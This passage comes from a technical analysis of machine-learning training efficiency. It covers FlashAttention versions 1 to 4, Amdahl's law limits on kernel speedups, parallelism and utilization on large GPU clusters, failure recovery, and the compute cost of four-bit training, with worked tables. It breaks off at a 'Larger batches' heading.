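Shah and colleagues supplied that gain in version 3. Part of the shortfall came from using the older chip's instructions, but they considered the kernel's step-by-step design the more basic problem. The H100 can move data, multiply matrices and compute exponentials at the same time, on separate hardware. In version 3, some groups of threads only fetch data while others compute, and one group's softmax runs during another group's matrix products. In one test setting, the full kernel ran at 661 trillion FLOP per second. Without the specialized groups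 it ran at 570, and without the overlap inside each group at 582. The best speed in any setting was 740 trillion, or 75% of peak. (Version 3 also has a faster eight-bit mode, whose coarser rounding could affect what the model learns.)

The bottleneck moved again on the B200, the generation after the H100. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) extended the roofline analysis to other parts of the chip by counting clock cycles. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with a head width of 128, the matrix products take 1,024 cycles on one processing unit, half as many as on an H100. The exponentials take 1,024 cycles on either chip, because Nvidia doubled the speed of the matrix units but not of the exponential unit. A kernel that did the two steps in turn would leave the matrix units idle half the time.

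The balance also depends on the model's head width. Narrower heads shorten the matrix products but don't change the number of exponentials, so with heads of width h the exponentials take 128/h times as long as the products. At width 64 they take twice as long, and the matrix units could work at most half the time even with perfect overlap.

Version 4 therefore computes some exponentials on ordinary arithmetic units with a polynomial. After rounding to 16 bits, the polynomial's largest relative error is 0.390%, compared with 0.389% for the dedicated unit. Version 4 also skips rescaling when the largest score has risen only slightly, and the final division corrects for this. Traffic to fast memory limits the backward pass, so version 4 reduces that traffic by letting two processing units share one operand of each product.

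| Version | Chip | Best speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | not given | 25–40% | 2–4× over optimized standard attention |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 50–73% | about 2× over version 1 |
| 2, same code | H100 | 335 | about 35% | |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | up to 75% | 1.5–2.0× over version 2 |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | up to 71% | up to 1.3× over Nvidia's cuDNN 9.13 |

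Multiplying the speedups together doesn't give one long-run gain, because they use different baselines on different chips. The shares of peak throughput are also not the same as the utilization U in F = U × P × H. They cover only attention, mostly at its most favorable sizes, and for the backward pass they include recomputed products, which U excludes.

A lead over a commercial library can also be brief. According to the team's post on *FlashAttention-4*, the newest cuDNN performs about as well because Nvidia has adopted many of the same techniques. The post gives FlashAttention-4's top speed as 1,605 trillion operations per second instead of 1,613 trillion.

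### The newest kernels

*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026 draft) reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on the B200, across 24 cases with up to 32,768 tokens. The kernel subtracts a fixed number from the attention scores instead of the running maximum, so it doesn't have to correct its totals when a larger score appears.

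The average combines two kinds of attention. The new kernel was 13.0% faster in the forward pass and 10.4% faster in the backward pass when every token attends to every other. Language models normally use causal attention, in which a token attends only to those before it. With causal attention, the new kernel was 8.0% faster in the backward pass but 1.5% slower in the forward pass. If the backward pass takes 2.5 times as long as the forward pass, in proportion to its number of matrix products, causal attention is about 5% faster overall.

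Further gains over version 4 require deep hardware expertise and repeated debugging, according to *AVO* (2026), which hands the search to AI agents.

### Amdahl's law

A kernel speeds up only its own part of a training run. If that part takes a share p of the running time and becomes k times as fast, then

speedup of the whole run = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Amdahl's law limits how much a faster kernel can speed up a training run. If attention takes 20% of the run's time and becomes twice as fast, the whole run becomes 1.11 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast attention kernel would make the run only 1.25 times as fast.

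Attention's share of the operations follows from the formula for training FLOP per token, 6N + 12 × layers × d × s, where N is the number of parameters, d the width and s the passage length. A standard Transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, which makes the first term 72 × layers × d². Dividing the attention term by the total gives

attention's share of FLOP = s / (6d + s)

ignoring causal masking, which lets a kernel skip nearly half of the attention work. For the 8-billion-parameter model that Hu trained, the formula gives 25%. The direct count was 22%, because that model has more parameters for its width than the formula assumes.

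In a model of width 4,096 trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, attention accounts for 14% of the operations. Making the model four times as wide lowers that share to 4%, and then lengthening the passages to 131,072 tokens raises it to 57%.

Amdahl's law needs the share of time, however, and attention usually runs further below peak than the other matrix products. On the H100, well-written kernels for large matrix products reach 80 to 90% of peak, while the second FlashAttention reached 35%. Taking 80% for everything outside attention gives the following estimates of what a developer would gain from an attention kernel twice as fast, which is the upper end of what version 3 delivered:

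| Width d | Passage length s | Share of FLOP | Share of time | Gain for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 14% | 28% | 1.16 |
| 16,384 | 4,096 | 4% | 9% | 1.05 |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 57% | 75% | 1.60 |

These estimates leave out small memory-bound operations and communication between chips. A faster attention kernel does not speed up either, so the actual gains would be smaller.

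Dao's training tests show the same pattern. He trained models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on eight A100s, with passages of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens:

| Model and passage length | Version 2 over no FlashAttention | Version 2 over version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 2,000 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion, 2,000 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 1.3 billion, 8,000 | 3.06 | 1.29 |
| 2.7 billion, 8,000 | 2.81 | 1.29 |

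A kernel about twice as fast as its predecessor in isolation sped up training by only 4 to 8% on the shorter passages and by 29% on the longer ones.

The law can also be used to estimate attention's share of training time from the measured speedup. For the smaller model to train 3.06 times as fast, standard attention must have taken at least 67% of the time, even if version 2 took none. At the usual width of 2,048 for a model of this size, standard attention accounted for only 40% of the operations. With short passages, it accounted for 14% of the operations but at least 28% of the time. These estimates assume that nothing else in the run changed, but the gap between time and operations is wide enough to make FLOP shares a poor guide to the value of a kernel.

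Dao reports 72% utilization for the fastest of these runs. He follows the convention of counting all of the attention computation, although causal masking makes about half of it unnecessary. Counting only half would lower the figure to about 60%.

The speedup measured for a full training run depends on the baseline as much as it does for a single kernel. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small in 2.7 days with the first FlashAttention, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software and 9.5 days with the widely used Hugging Face implementation. FlashAttention was therefore 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM and 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face. A team using Hugging Face could have doubled its training speed without FlashAttention by switching to Megatron-LM.

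### What changes as runs grow

If a developer trains the same model on ten times as much data, each chip runs the same kernels on matrices of the same size, for ten times as many steps. Training compute rises tenfold, and the speedup from a faster kernel stays the same. In this sense the multiplier is independent of scale, because the way a kernel works does not depend on the total compute of the run.

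Developers rarely scale up by adding data alone, though. If they increase parameters and data in equal proportion and keep the ratio of depth to width constant, parameters grow with the cube of the width and compute with its sixth power. Increasing the width from 4,096 to 16,384 then takes about 4,100 times as much compute. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the gain from the faster attention kernel falls from 1.16 to 1.05 over that range. The decline is slow per tenfold increase in compute, but it removes more than two-thirds of the benefit.

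Longer passages instead raise attention's share of FLOP. In the same scenario, passage length would have to grow by about 47% with every tenfold increase in compute to keep that share constant. It has often grown faster. In 2023 Dao described 2,000 tokens as the standard limit and listed new models with limits of 32,000 to 100,000. These limits are for the passages a finished model accepts. If a developer trains on long passages only in a short final stage, the larger gain applies only to that stage.

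Developers can train on longer passages partly because kernels are faster. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on passages of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM needed for passages a quarter as long, and perplexity improved from 18.2 to 17.5. Using a kernel this way changes the learning procedure, so the improvement is not purely a systems gain. Longer passages also make attention a larger part of the run, so further attention speedups become more valuable.

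The gain from a faster kernel also depends on other features of the model. On a B200, narrow attention heads shift the work toward exponentials. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that FlashAttention saves more when several heads share the same keys and values, as in many recent models, because there is less data to move.

Developers tend to train their largest models on their newest hardware, so the chip often changes along with the size of the run. Someone comparing an old, small run with a new, large one could therefore mistake hardware effects, like the drop from 73% to 35%, for effects of scale. Using chips of the same generation does not always avoid this problem. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell chip cannot fully exploit the data-center version, which moves data to its matrix units differently.

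A kernel's gain is therefore better described as a function of model shape, passage length and chip than of compute. The same kernel can speed up two runs with equal training FLOP by factors of 1.05 and 1.60 if the first uses short passages and the second long ones. A growth model with a single multiplier gets the average right as long as developers keep roughly the same mix of model shapes and passage lengths as they scale. If they change the mix, the multiplier will drift in a direction that depends on their choices, and an analyst who sees only compute and speed could not distinguish that drift from a true dependence on scale.

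## Parallelism across many chips

A faster kernel speeds up the arithmetic inside each chip. In a large run, thousands of chips also have to exchange results at every step, and they sit idle when those results arrive late. Better parallelism reduces this idle time. Small clusters have little idle time to remove, so a gain from parallelism is much less likely than a kernel gain to be the same at every scale.

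### Four ways to divide a model

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate the gradient (the correction to every parameter) and update the model. With data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then add up their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, so every copy makes the same update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, show that each chip must receive about two numbers per parameter, almost regardless of how many chips take part.

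Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so with sharded data parallelism each chip stores only a slice of the parameters. Before running a layer, each chip collects the layer's missing slices from the others, and later it receives the summed gradient for its own slice. Plain data parallelism can exchange gradients in the background, but with sharding a layer can't start until its parameters have arrived.

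Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among several chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips must add these up before starting the next layer. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its output to the next.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, trained with 16-bit numbers. If each copy of the model processes 8,192 tokens per step, each chip receives roughly this much data:

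| Method | What a chip holds | What it receives | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | Summed gradients | 28 GB |
| Sharded data | A slice of the parameters | Parameters, then summed gradients | 28 GB |
| Tensor | Part of every matrix | Summed results of every layer | 17 GB |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Output of neighboring layers | 0.13 GB |

The first two amounts stay the same if the chips process more tokens per step, while the last two grow in proportion. On the H100 machines that Fernandez and colleagues used, the links inside an eight-chip machine carry 900 GB per second for each chip, while the network between machines carries 400 GB per second shared by all eight. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism, which requires frequent exchanges, inside one machine. They also have separate methods for dividing long passages and for placing the parts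 of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

Pipeline parallelism sends the least data but has a different cost. The last chip has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first chip runs out of work before the corrections come back. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

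idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

Suppose a batch contains 512 microbatches and each copy of the model is a pipeline of eight chips. With 64 chips, eight copies each process 64 microbatches, and the chips are idle 10% of the time. With 512 chips, 64 copies each process eight microbatches, and the idle share rises to 47%.

One remedy is interleaving, which gives each chip several separate groups of layers, so every microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. With four groups per chip, m in the formula becomes 4m. The idle share falls to 3% on 64 chips and 18% on 512, but the chips send about four times as many messages. If the network can handle those messages, the same software change makes training 1.08 times as fast on the small cluster and 1.54 times as fast on the large one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time completely by postponing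 part of the backward pass. It needs at least 2p − 1 microbatches, or 15 in this example, which is more than the larger cluster has.

### Hiding communication behind arithmetic

A chip can transfer data and do arithmetic at the same time because the two use mostly separate hardware. If a step contains 0.5 seconds of arithmetic and 0.3 seconds of transfers that can fully overlap with it, the step takes 0.5 seconds, and halving the transfer time would not make it faster. On a larger cluster where the transfers take 0.7 seconds, the chips wait for the last 0.2 seconds. This waiting is called exposed communication, and halving the transfer time would make the step 1.4 times as fast.

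How much communication developers can hide depends on the type of parallelism. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Meta, tensor-parallel communication is often fully exposed, pipeline transfers are partly hidden, and data-parallel exchanges are large but mostly hidden. According to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), one training step typically involves hundreds of exchanges, because each layer needs its own. Overlap also uses some of the chip's arithmetic capacity, since the chip has to add up incoming numbers. On an H100, Nvidia's standard communication library uses 4 of the chip's 132 processing units for an all-reduce.

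Communication between machines could already take up much of training time before language models dominated the field. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), Coleman, Kang and colleagues studied entries to two training-speed competitions. The entries used between 2 and 640 processors, and those that spread training over several machines often spent more than half their time on communication, even on fast networks.

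### From 8 to 2,048 chips

Fernandez and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of how the time chips spend waiting grows with cluster size. They trained Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on passages of 4,096 tokens and recorded when each chip was computing, transferring data or both. Each measurement averages 50 training steps after 10 warm-up steps, so it reflects steady running speed and excludes restarts and failures.

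In the main experiment, each chip processed two passages per step with a 7-billion-parameter model, using only sharded data parallelism. The cluster grew from 8 to 2,048 H100s, and the batch grew with it. Up to 128 chips, transfers between chips were short enough to overlap fully with computation. Beyond that, chips always spent some time waiting for data, and at 2,048 chips each chip processed 37% fewer tokens per second than at 128. With 16 times as many chips, the cluster therefore processed tokens only about 10 times as fast. Power per chip fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy.

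This drop comes from the route the data takes, since the amount of data per chip hardly changes with the number of chips. For the exchanges that sharding requires, the communication library arranges the chips in a ring, and each piece of data passes from neighbor to neighbor. That takes 127 hops in a ring of 128 chips and 2,047 in a ring of 2,048, and each hop adds a small delay. For the all-reduce of plain data parallelism, the library can use a tree, where the number of hops grows much more slowly. In separate tests on 4 to 512 machines, the all-reduce scaled well, unlike the ring exchanges.

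The fixed-batch experiment, in which utilization fell from 40% on 2 machines to under 15% on 32, is a harsher test. The batch contained only 32 passages for up to 256 chips, so each passage had to be split among several chips, leaving each chip very little arithmetic to do during its data transfers. Sixteen times the hardware did less than six times the work, even though the researchers chose the best combination of methods at each size. But 32 passages are only about 131,000 tokens, while batches in large runs contain millions. A second test, with models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 chips, was closer to real conditions, and utilization still fell by more than 30%.

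A small amount of tensor or pipeline parallelism recovered much of the loss. Both add communication, but when two or four chips share one copy of the model, the ring for the sharded exchanges is half or a quarter as long. On 256 chips, splitting each copy over two or four chips was faster than sharded data parallelism alone. Splitting it over more than eight chips, and so across machines, sharply increased the time chips spent waiting. On 2,048 chips, tensor parallelism raised throughput by 52.6%. Earlier studies recommended using as little of it as possible, but they used plain data parallelism, which scales better than the sharded kind.

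The chip also affects how much transfer time is exposed. The same training job, with the best configuration for each chip, reached 60% utilization on A100s and 41% on H100s. The H100 has more than three times the A100's peak speed but only 1.5 times the bandwidth inside a machine and twice the bandwidth between machines, so the arithmetic finishes sooner and hides less of the transfer time. Each H100 was still about 2.2 times as fast as an A100.

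### A gain that grows with the cluster

The effect on the scaling law follows from a simple assumption. Let utilization fall as a power of the number of chips N:

U = U₀ × (N/N₀)^(−γ)

Here U₀ is the utilization on a reference cluster of N₀ chips, and γ measures how quickly it declines. If a run lasts a fixed time, say three months, the chip-hours H are proportional to N. Since F = U × P × H, useful training compute then grows only as H^(1−γ). Substituting this into the scaling law gives

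reducible loss ∝ H^(−α(1−γ))

A falling U therefore makes the curve of loss against chip-hours flatter than the curve of loss against FLOP. A new method with a smaller exponent, γ′, makes it steeper again, and its advantage over the old method is

gain = U′/U ∝ N^(γ−γ′)

The gain is the same at every scale only if the two exponents are equal. Otherwise it grows with cluster size, much as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute. A kernel that raises U by the same proportion at every scale changes U₀ but not γ.

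In the main experiment by Fernandez and colleagues, throughput per chip fell to 63% as the cluster grew 16-fold, from 128 to 2,048 chips, which gives γ ≈ 0.17. A method that removed the decline completely would give no speedup at 128 chips, 1.26× at 512 and 1.6× at 2,048. Tensor parallelism gave a measured speedup of 1.53× at 2,048 chips, close to that maximum. With the Transformer exponent α = 0.093, halving the reducible loss would take nearly 8,000 times as many chip-hours at γ = 0.17, compared with about 1,700 times if utilization stayed constant.

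This contradicts the premise that a systems gain multiplies useful FLOP per chip-hour by the same factor at every scale. The relevant scale, though, is the number of chips, not training compute as such. If a developer trains the same model for ten times as long on the same cluster, γ has no effect.

The γ of 0.17 is not a reliable guide to the largest runs. It comes from two points on a curve that was nearly flat below 128 chips, so the decline is not really a power law. The value also depends heavily on the setup, and the fixed-batch experiment implies a γ of at least 0.35.

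Developers of frontier models also make the model larger when they add chips. This helps with tensor parallelism, because doubling the width of a matrix quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the results to exchange. A larger model may not help with sharding, since it has more parameters to collect. Fernandez and colleagues found that exposed communication increased as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, even with the best configuration for each model.

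Frontier developers also combine several methods, and this changes which chips have to exchange data. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, trained a model with several trillion parameters at Meta on 98,304 H100s. They divided the chips into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. The chips used sharded data, tensor and pipeline parallelism within each group and exchanged only gradients between groups. Each ring that exchanged gradients across the groups therefore had 12 members instead of 98,304.

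This arrangement suits Meta's network. Si and colleagues report that messages between racks in the same zone take 7 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, and those between buildings take 30 times as long. The groups can tolerate these delays because they exchange gradients during the backward pass, while the chips still have arithmetic to do.

### Utilization in real runs

If the decline measured with sharded data parallelism were unavoidable, the largest runs would have very low utilization. The published figures don't show this.

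*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% utilization on 128 H100s, with hardly any variation between runs. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports nearly linear scaling of a 7-billion-parameter model from 16 to 256 A100s, although elsewhere it lists only 128 A100s in the cluster. At 256 chips, each performed 144 trillion FLOP per second, or 46% of peak. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which covers two small models for Turkish legal text, reports median utilization of only 19 to 20% on 400 H100s.

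Utilization for Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, has to be calculated from the reported totals. *Apertus* (2025) gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, which comes to 32% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Those chip-hours exclude loading, failures, downtime and slow running early on. The report also estimates that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips with overheads included. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, which would put utilization at 21%.

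Salpekar and colleagues measured about 450 trillion FLOP per second per chip on Meta's 98,304 chips. They don't state the run's precision. The measured rate is 45% of peak if the arithmetic was 16-bit, or about 23% if it was 8-bit.

| Run | Chips | Utilization | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100 | 56% | Average over training runs |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 256 A100 | 46% | Scaling test |
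| *Mecellem Models* | 400 H100 | 19–20% | Median during training |
| *Apertus* | 4,096 Grace Hopper | 32% | Worked out, without overheads |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 98,304 H100 | 45% | Steady speed, if 16-bit |

A cluster of 400 chips has the lowest utilization in the table, and one of 98,304 has more than twice as much. These projects trained very different models with different amounts of engineering effort, so the comparison is almost no evidence of how any one method scales. A small team with 400 chips may not find it worthwhile to tune its software for months, but for a developer with 98,304, an extra percentage point of utilization adds as much computing as about a thousand chips running at peak speed.

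Developers with clusters that large do invest in such work. Si and colleagues rewrote Nvidia's communication library to train Llama 4, which shortened each training step by up to 12%. That figure is the maximum they report across several cluster sizes, so it isn't clear whether the gain grew with the number of chips. Startup time on 96,000 chips fell by a factor of up to 11, which matters because the run must restart after every failure.

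### Time lost to failures

Utilization measured while training runs steadily leaves out the hours when a run makes no progress. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops the whole run until the developer replaces it and every chip reloads the last saved copy of the model. The share of time lost is roughly the length of a restart divided by the time between failures. A larger cluster fails more often, and Salpekar and colleagues found that it also takes longer to restart. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

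On about 32,000 chips, a recurring training job at Meta made progress 95 to 97% of the time. Hardware faults, most often in the chips' memory, caused 78% of the interruptions. For 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. Utilization of 45% during training would then average 20% over all chip-hours.

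Their remedy uses the 12 copies of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 continue. The returning group loads the current model from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for that step, which leaves it in the same state as the others. By their estimate, the whole run stops for only 3 minutes per failure and continues at 11/12 of its speed for the remaining 7 minutes of the repair. The effective share of training time rises from 44% to 80%.

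The new method therefore gives a 1.8× speedup on 100,000 chips. On 32,000 chips the speedup could be at most 1.05×, because synchronous training lost no more than 5% of the time there.

The size of the gain on the larger cluster is less certain than the contrast. Salpekar and colleagues tested the method at full scale only once, by shutting down one group. The run stopped for almost 5 minutes in total, and the 3-minute estimate assumes that two corrections made afterwards work as intended. Without them, the effective share would be about 72%.

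A failure every 18 minutes is also hard to reconcile with the earlier job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight chips, that rate implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips. Synchronous training would then be effective 80% of the time and the new method 93%, a gain of only 1.16×. That gain is still well above what the method could achieve on 32,000 chips.

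The method is not purely a systems gain, because the batch shrinks whenever a group is missing. Salpekar and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on 256 chips with frequent simulated failures. They saw some short-term fluctuation but no distinguishable effect on the final loss or on tests such as coding. They acknowledge that they can only guess whether this holds for a model with trillions of parameters, since repeating such a run for comparison would be too expensive.

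### How far the methods can stretch

So far, developers have offset falling utilization with better methods. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked at what size this stops working. Their model of distributed training searches all combinations of the known methods and selects the fastest for a given cluster, so it estimates how much utilization would still decline under ideal parallelization.

For a three-month run on H100s, their best estimate is that utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they define as the start of a substantial decline. The estimate is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for A100s and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models on H100s. At roughly 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible at any utilization.

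The upper limit on a training run's compute comes from delays that adding chips cannot shorten. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks of two matrix products each. A training step goes through all 200 products forward and then backward, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the exchange of results. One step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2.2 billion steps in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can process about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That is enough to train about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training run uses 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

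The lower limit mostly comes from bandwidth. Splitting a matrix across more chips makes each piece smaller, and a smaller piece requires less arithmetic for each number the chip receives. Once the pieces are too small, the transfers take longer than the arithmetic, and overlapping the two no longer keeps the chip busy.

In this range, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall as N^(−1/3) if developers combine three forms of parallelism and as N^(−1/4) if they combine four. The fourth form would therefore raise utilization by a factor proportional to N^(1/12), which grows by about 21% with every tenfold increase in chips. When delays are the limit instead, utilization falls as 1/N. This is the case γ = 1, where extra chips add nothing to useful compute and the loss stops improving.

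These thresholds are very sensitive to the assumptions. Both depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch at a given depth quadruples them. The baseline assumes that the largest useful batch grows slowly, as the sixth root of training compute. A more optimistic exponent of about one-third moves the lower threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The batch size at which extra data in each step stops helping depends on how the model learns, so the limit on this systems gain depends partly on learning research.

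The calculation also leaves out failures, most of the attention computation, and any need to recompute intermediate results. All three omissions make it too favorable to large runs. At 100,000 chips, failures may already reduce utilization far more than the limits the model includes.

Current clusters are well below the lower threshold. Meta's 98,304 chips, each running at 450 trillion FLOP per second for 90 days without interruption, would perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a sixtieth of it. Fernandez and colleagues measured the 37% drop on a cluster that could perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. The drop came from a weakness of one method rather than a physical limit, so tensor parallelism could remove most of it.

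Steady utilization can therefore hide a large gain. Suppose a developer reports 40% utilization on 2,000 chips and, two years later, 40% on 20,000. U has not changed, but if the old method has a γ of 0.17, it would have reached only 27% on the larger cluster. The new method therefore provides a gain of about 1.5× there and perhaps none on the original 2,000 chips. An analyst who estimates progress from reported utilization would miss this gain, and one who measured it on the 20,000 chips would be wrong to apply it to smaller runs.

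## Techniques that change both speed and learning

The argument for systems gains starts from the premise that they leave the curve of loss against FLOP unchanged. FlashAttention meets that condition because the chip computes the same function with different rounding. Many other techniques that have made training cheaper change what the model learns as well as how fast the chips run. For these, the gain in chip-hours is

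gain = (A′ × U′ × P′) / (A × U × P)

where the primes mark values after the change. P can change even on the same chip, because its peak speed depends on the number format.

### Fewer bits per number

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to move, and a chip's matrix units multiply them faster. Developers have therefore gone from 16-bit training to 8-bit and, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 4-bit. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so Nvidia's NVFP4 format adds a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers.

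A narrower format raises P but usually lowers U, because the work outside the matrix products doesn't speed up. Hu's four-bit run processed 1.98 times as many tokens per second as the 16-bit run. If the chip's four-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak, P quadrupled and U fell from 44% to about 22%.

The effect on A seems small at eight bits. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained faster with no loss of performance. At four bits, performance drops measurably. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 430 million parameters in many combinations of formats. Its loss was 3.245 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.280, or 1.07% higher, with the best recipe that used four bits throughout. Rounding only in the forward pass raised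 the loss by 0.94 to 1.22%, and rounding only in the backward pass raised it by 0.32 to 0.72%.

A 1% higher loss sounds negligible, but the scaling exponent is so small that it can cost a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues restate a law from 2022 with a floor of 1.69 and

reducible loss = (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / F)^(1/6.5)

At 10²² FLOP, this gives a reducible loss of 0.45 and a total loss of 2.14. Hu's four-bit loss was 2.11% higher than the 16-bit loss, which would be a difference of 0.045 here. A 16-bit run could reach that higher loss with 1/1.87 of the compute, so a 1.98-fold speedup would shrink to a net gain of 1.06-fold. This estimate is rough because the law comes from other models and data, but it shows how a higher loss can cancel most of the benefit of doubling the speed.

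### Three forms the rounding penalty could take

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) models low precision as a reduction in model size. A model with N parameters behaves like one with ρN, where ρ is below 1 and depends only on the format. Because training compute is proportional to N, a low-precision run with F FLOP matches a full-precision run with ρF. Learning efficiency is therefore multiplied by ρ at every scale, and the net gain, which is ρ times the format's speedup, does not depend on scale. The paper accordingly finds that the best precision, the one with the highest net gain, is in general independent of compute. It adds that going below four bits would require models more than four times as large.

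Kim and colleagues describe an error that neither more parameters nor more data can remove. Their example is a model with one weight, which should ideally be ¼ but which the chip must round to a whole number. Training keeps an unrounded copy of the weight and corrects it using the error of the rounded one. While the rounded weight is 0, the corrections push the copy up until it rounds to 1. The error is then three times as large in the other direction, so one correction undoes three earlier ones. The rounded weight keeps repeating the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0, and the average loss stays above what a constant 0 would give, even with more or smaller steps.

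On held-out runs, the new law had a mean squared error 1.6 to 11 times lower than that of an earlier law without the persistent terms. Removing the forward-pass term tripled the error, while removing the backward-pass term barely changed it.

A persistent error makes the net gain shrink with scale, since a fixed penalty is worth more compute when the reducible loss is small. The table applies the 2022 law to a hypothetical format that doubles speed but permanently adds 0.02 to the loss, somewhat more than half of the increase that Kim and colleagues measured for their best four-bit recipe:

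| Training FLOP | Reducible loss in 16-bit | Change in A | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.91 | × 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 10²² | 0.45 | × 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | × 0.57 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | × 0.33 | 0.7 |

Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their fitted law. They assume eight-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit. If four-bit arithmetic is three times as fast, the best choice for the forward pass changes from four bits to eight at about 10²⁰ FLOP. By about 5 × 10²² FLOP, eight bits are better in both passes. Four bits remain the better choice up to a larger amount of compute in the backward pass because it does two-thirds of the arithmetic and tolerates rounding better.

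*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) also finds that, when compute is limited, the most compute-efficient precision rises with the amount of training data. In its scaling law, the rounding penalty grows with the data.

*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) is a theoretical study of stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out. In its analysis, the scaling exponent depends on where in the calculation the rounding happens, which would change the slope of the curve of loss against FLOP. Low precision need not create a floor in the loss if the model and the training time both grow.

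### Four-bit training at full size

Kim and colleagues' largest models had 910 million parameters and were trained on at most 35.8 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Their prediction for both passes extrapolates to 250 times that much compute.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger training run in NVFP4, a four-bit format. The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To estimate the penalty, the developers switched copies of the model to 16-bit arithmetic at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss with four-bit training was less than 0.4% higher than with 16-bit.

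On the 2022 curve, even a gap of 0.33% at this size would waste about a fifth of the FLOP. The true gap may also be larger, because each comparison model had already trained on trillions of tokens in four-bit and might not have recovered fully. From the two earlier starting points, the gap widened from about 0.28% to 0.33% or slightly more during the 16-bit training. From the last starting point, it shrank to 0.03%, but training there was becoming unstable in both formats. The run shows that four-bit training works at this size. It does not show whether four-bit was the cheapest choice, because NVIDIA reports neither an eight-bit run nor the speedup over 16-bit.

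The last 15% of the model's layers and several other components also stayed in higher precision than four bits. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* An 8-billion-parameter model trained entirely in four bits diverged after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the network in 16-bit, it completed a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a full 16-bit run. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the final loss was less than 0.81% above the 16-bit result. These exceptions reduce the speedup, as Amdahl's law implies. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in 16-bit and the rest runs three times as fast, the arithmetic as a whole runs only 2.3 times as fast.

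Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. A developer who measured the gain in a short test could therefore get the wrong multiplier and also choose the wrong recipe.

### Larger batches

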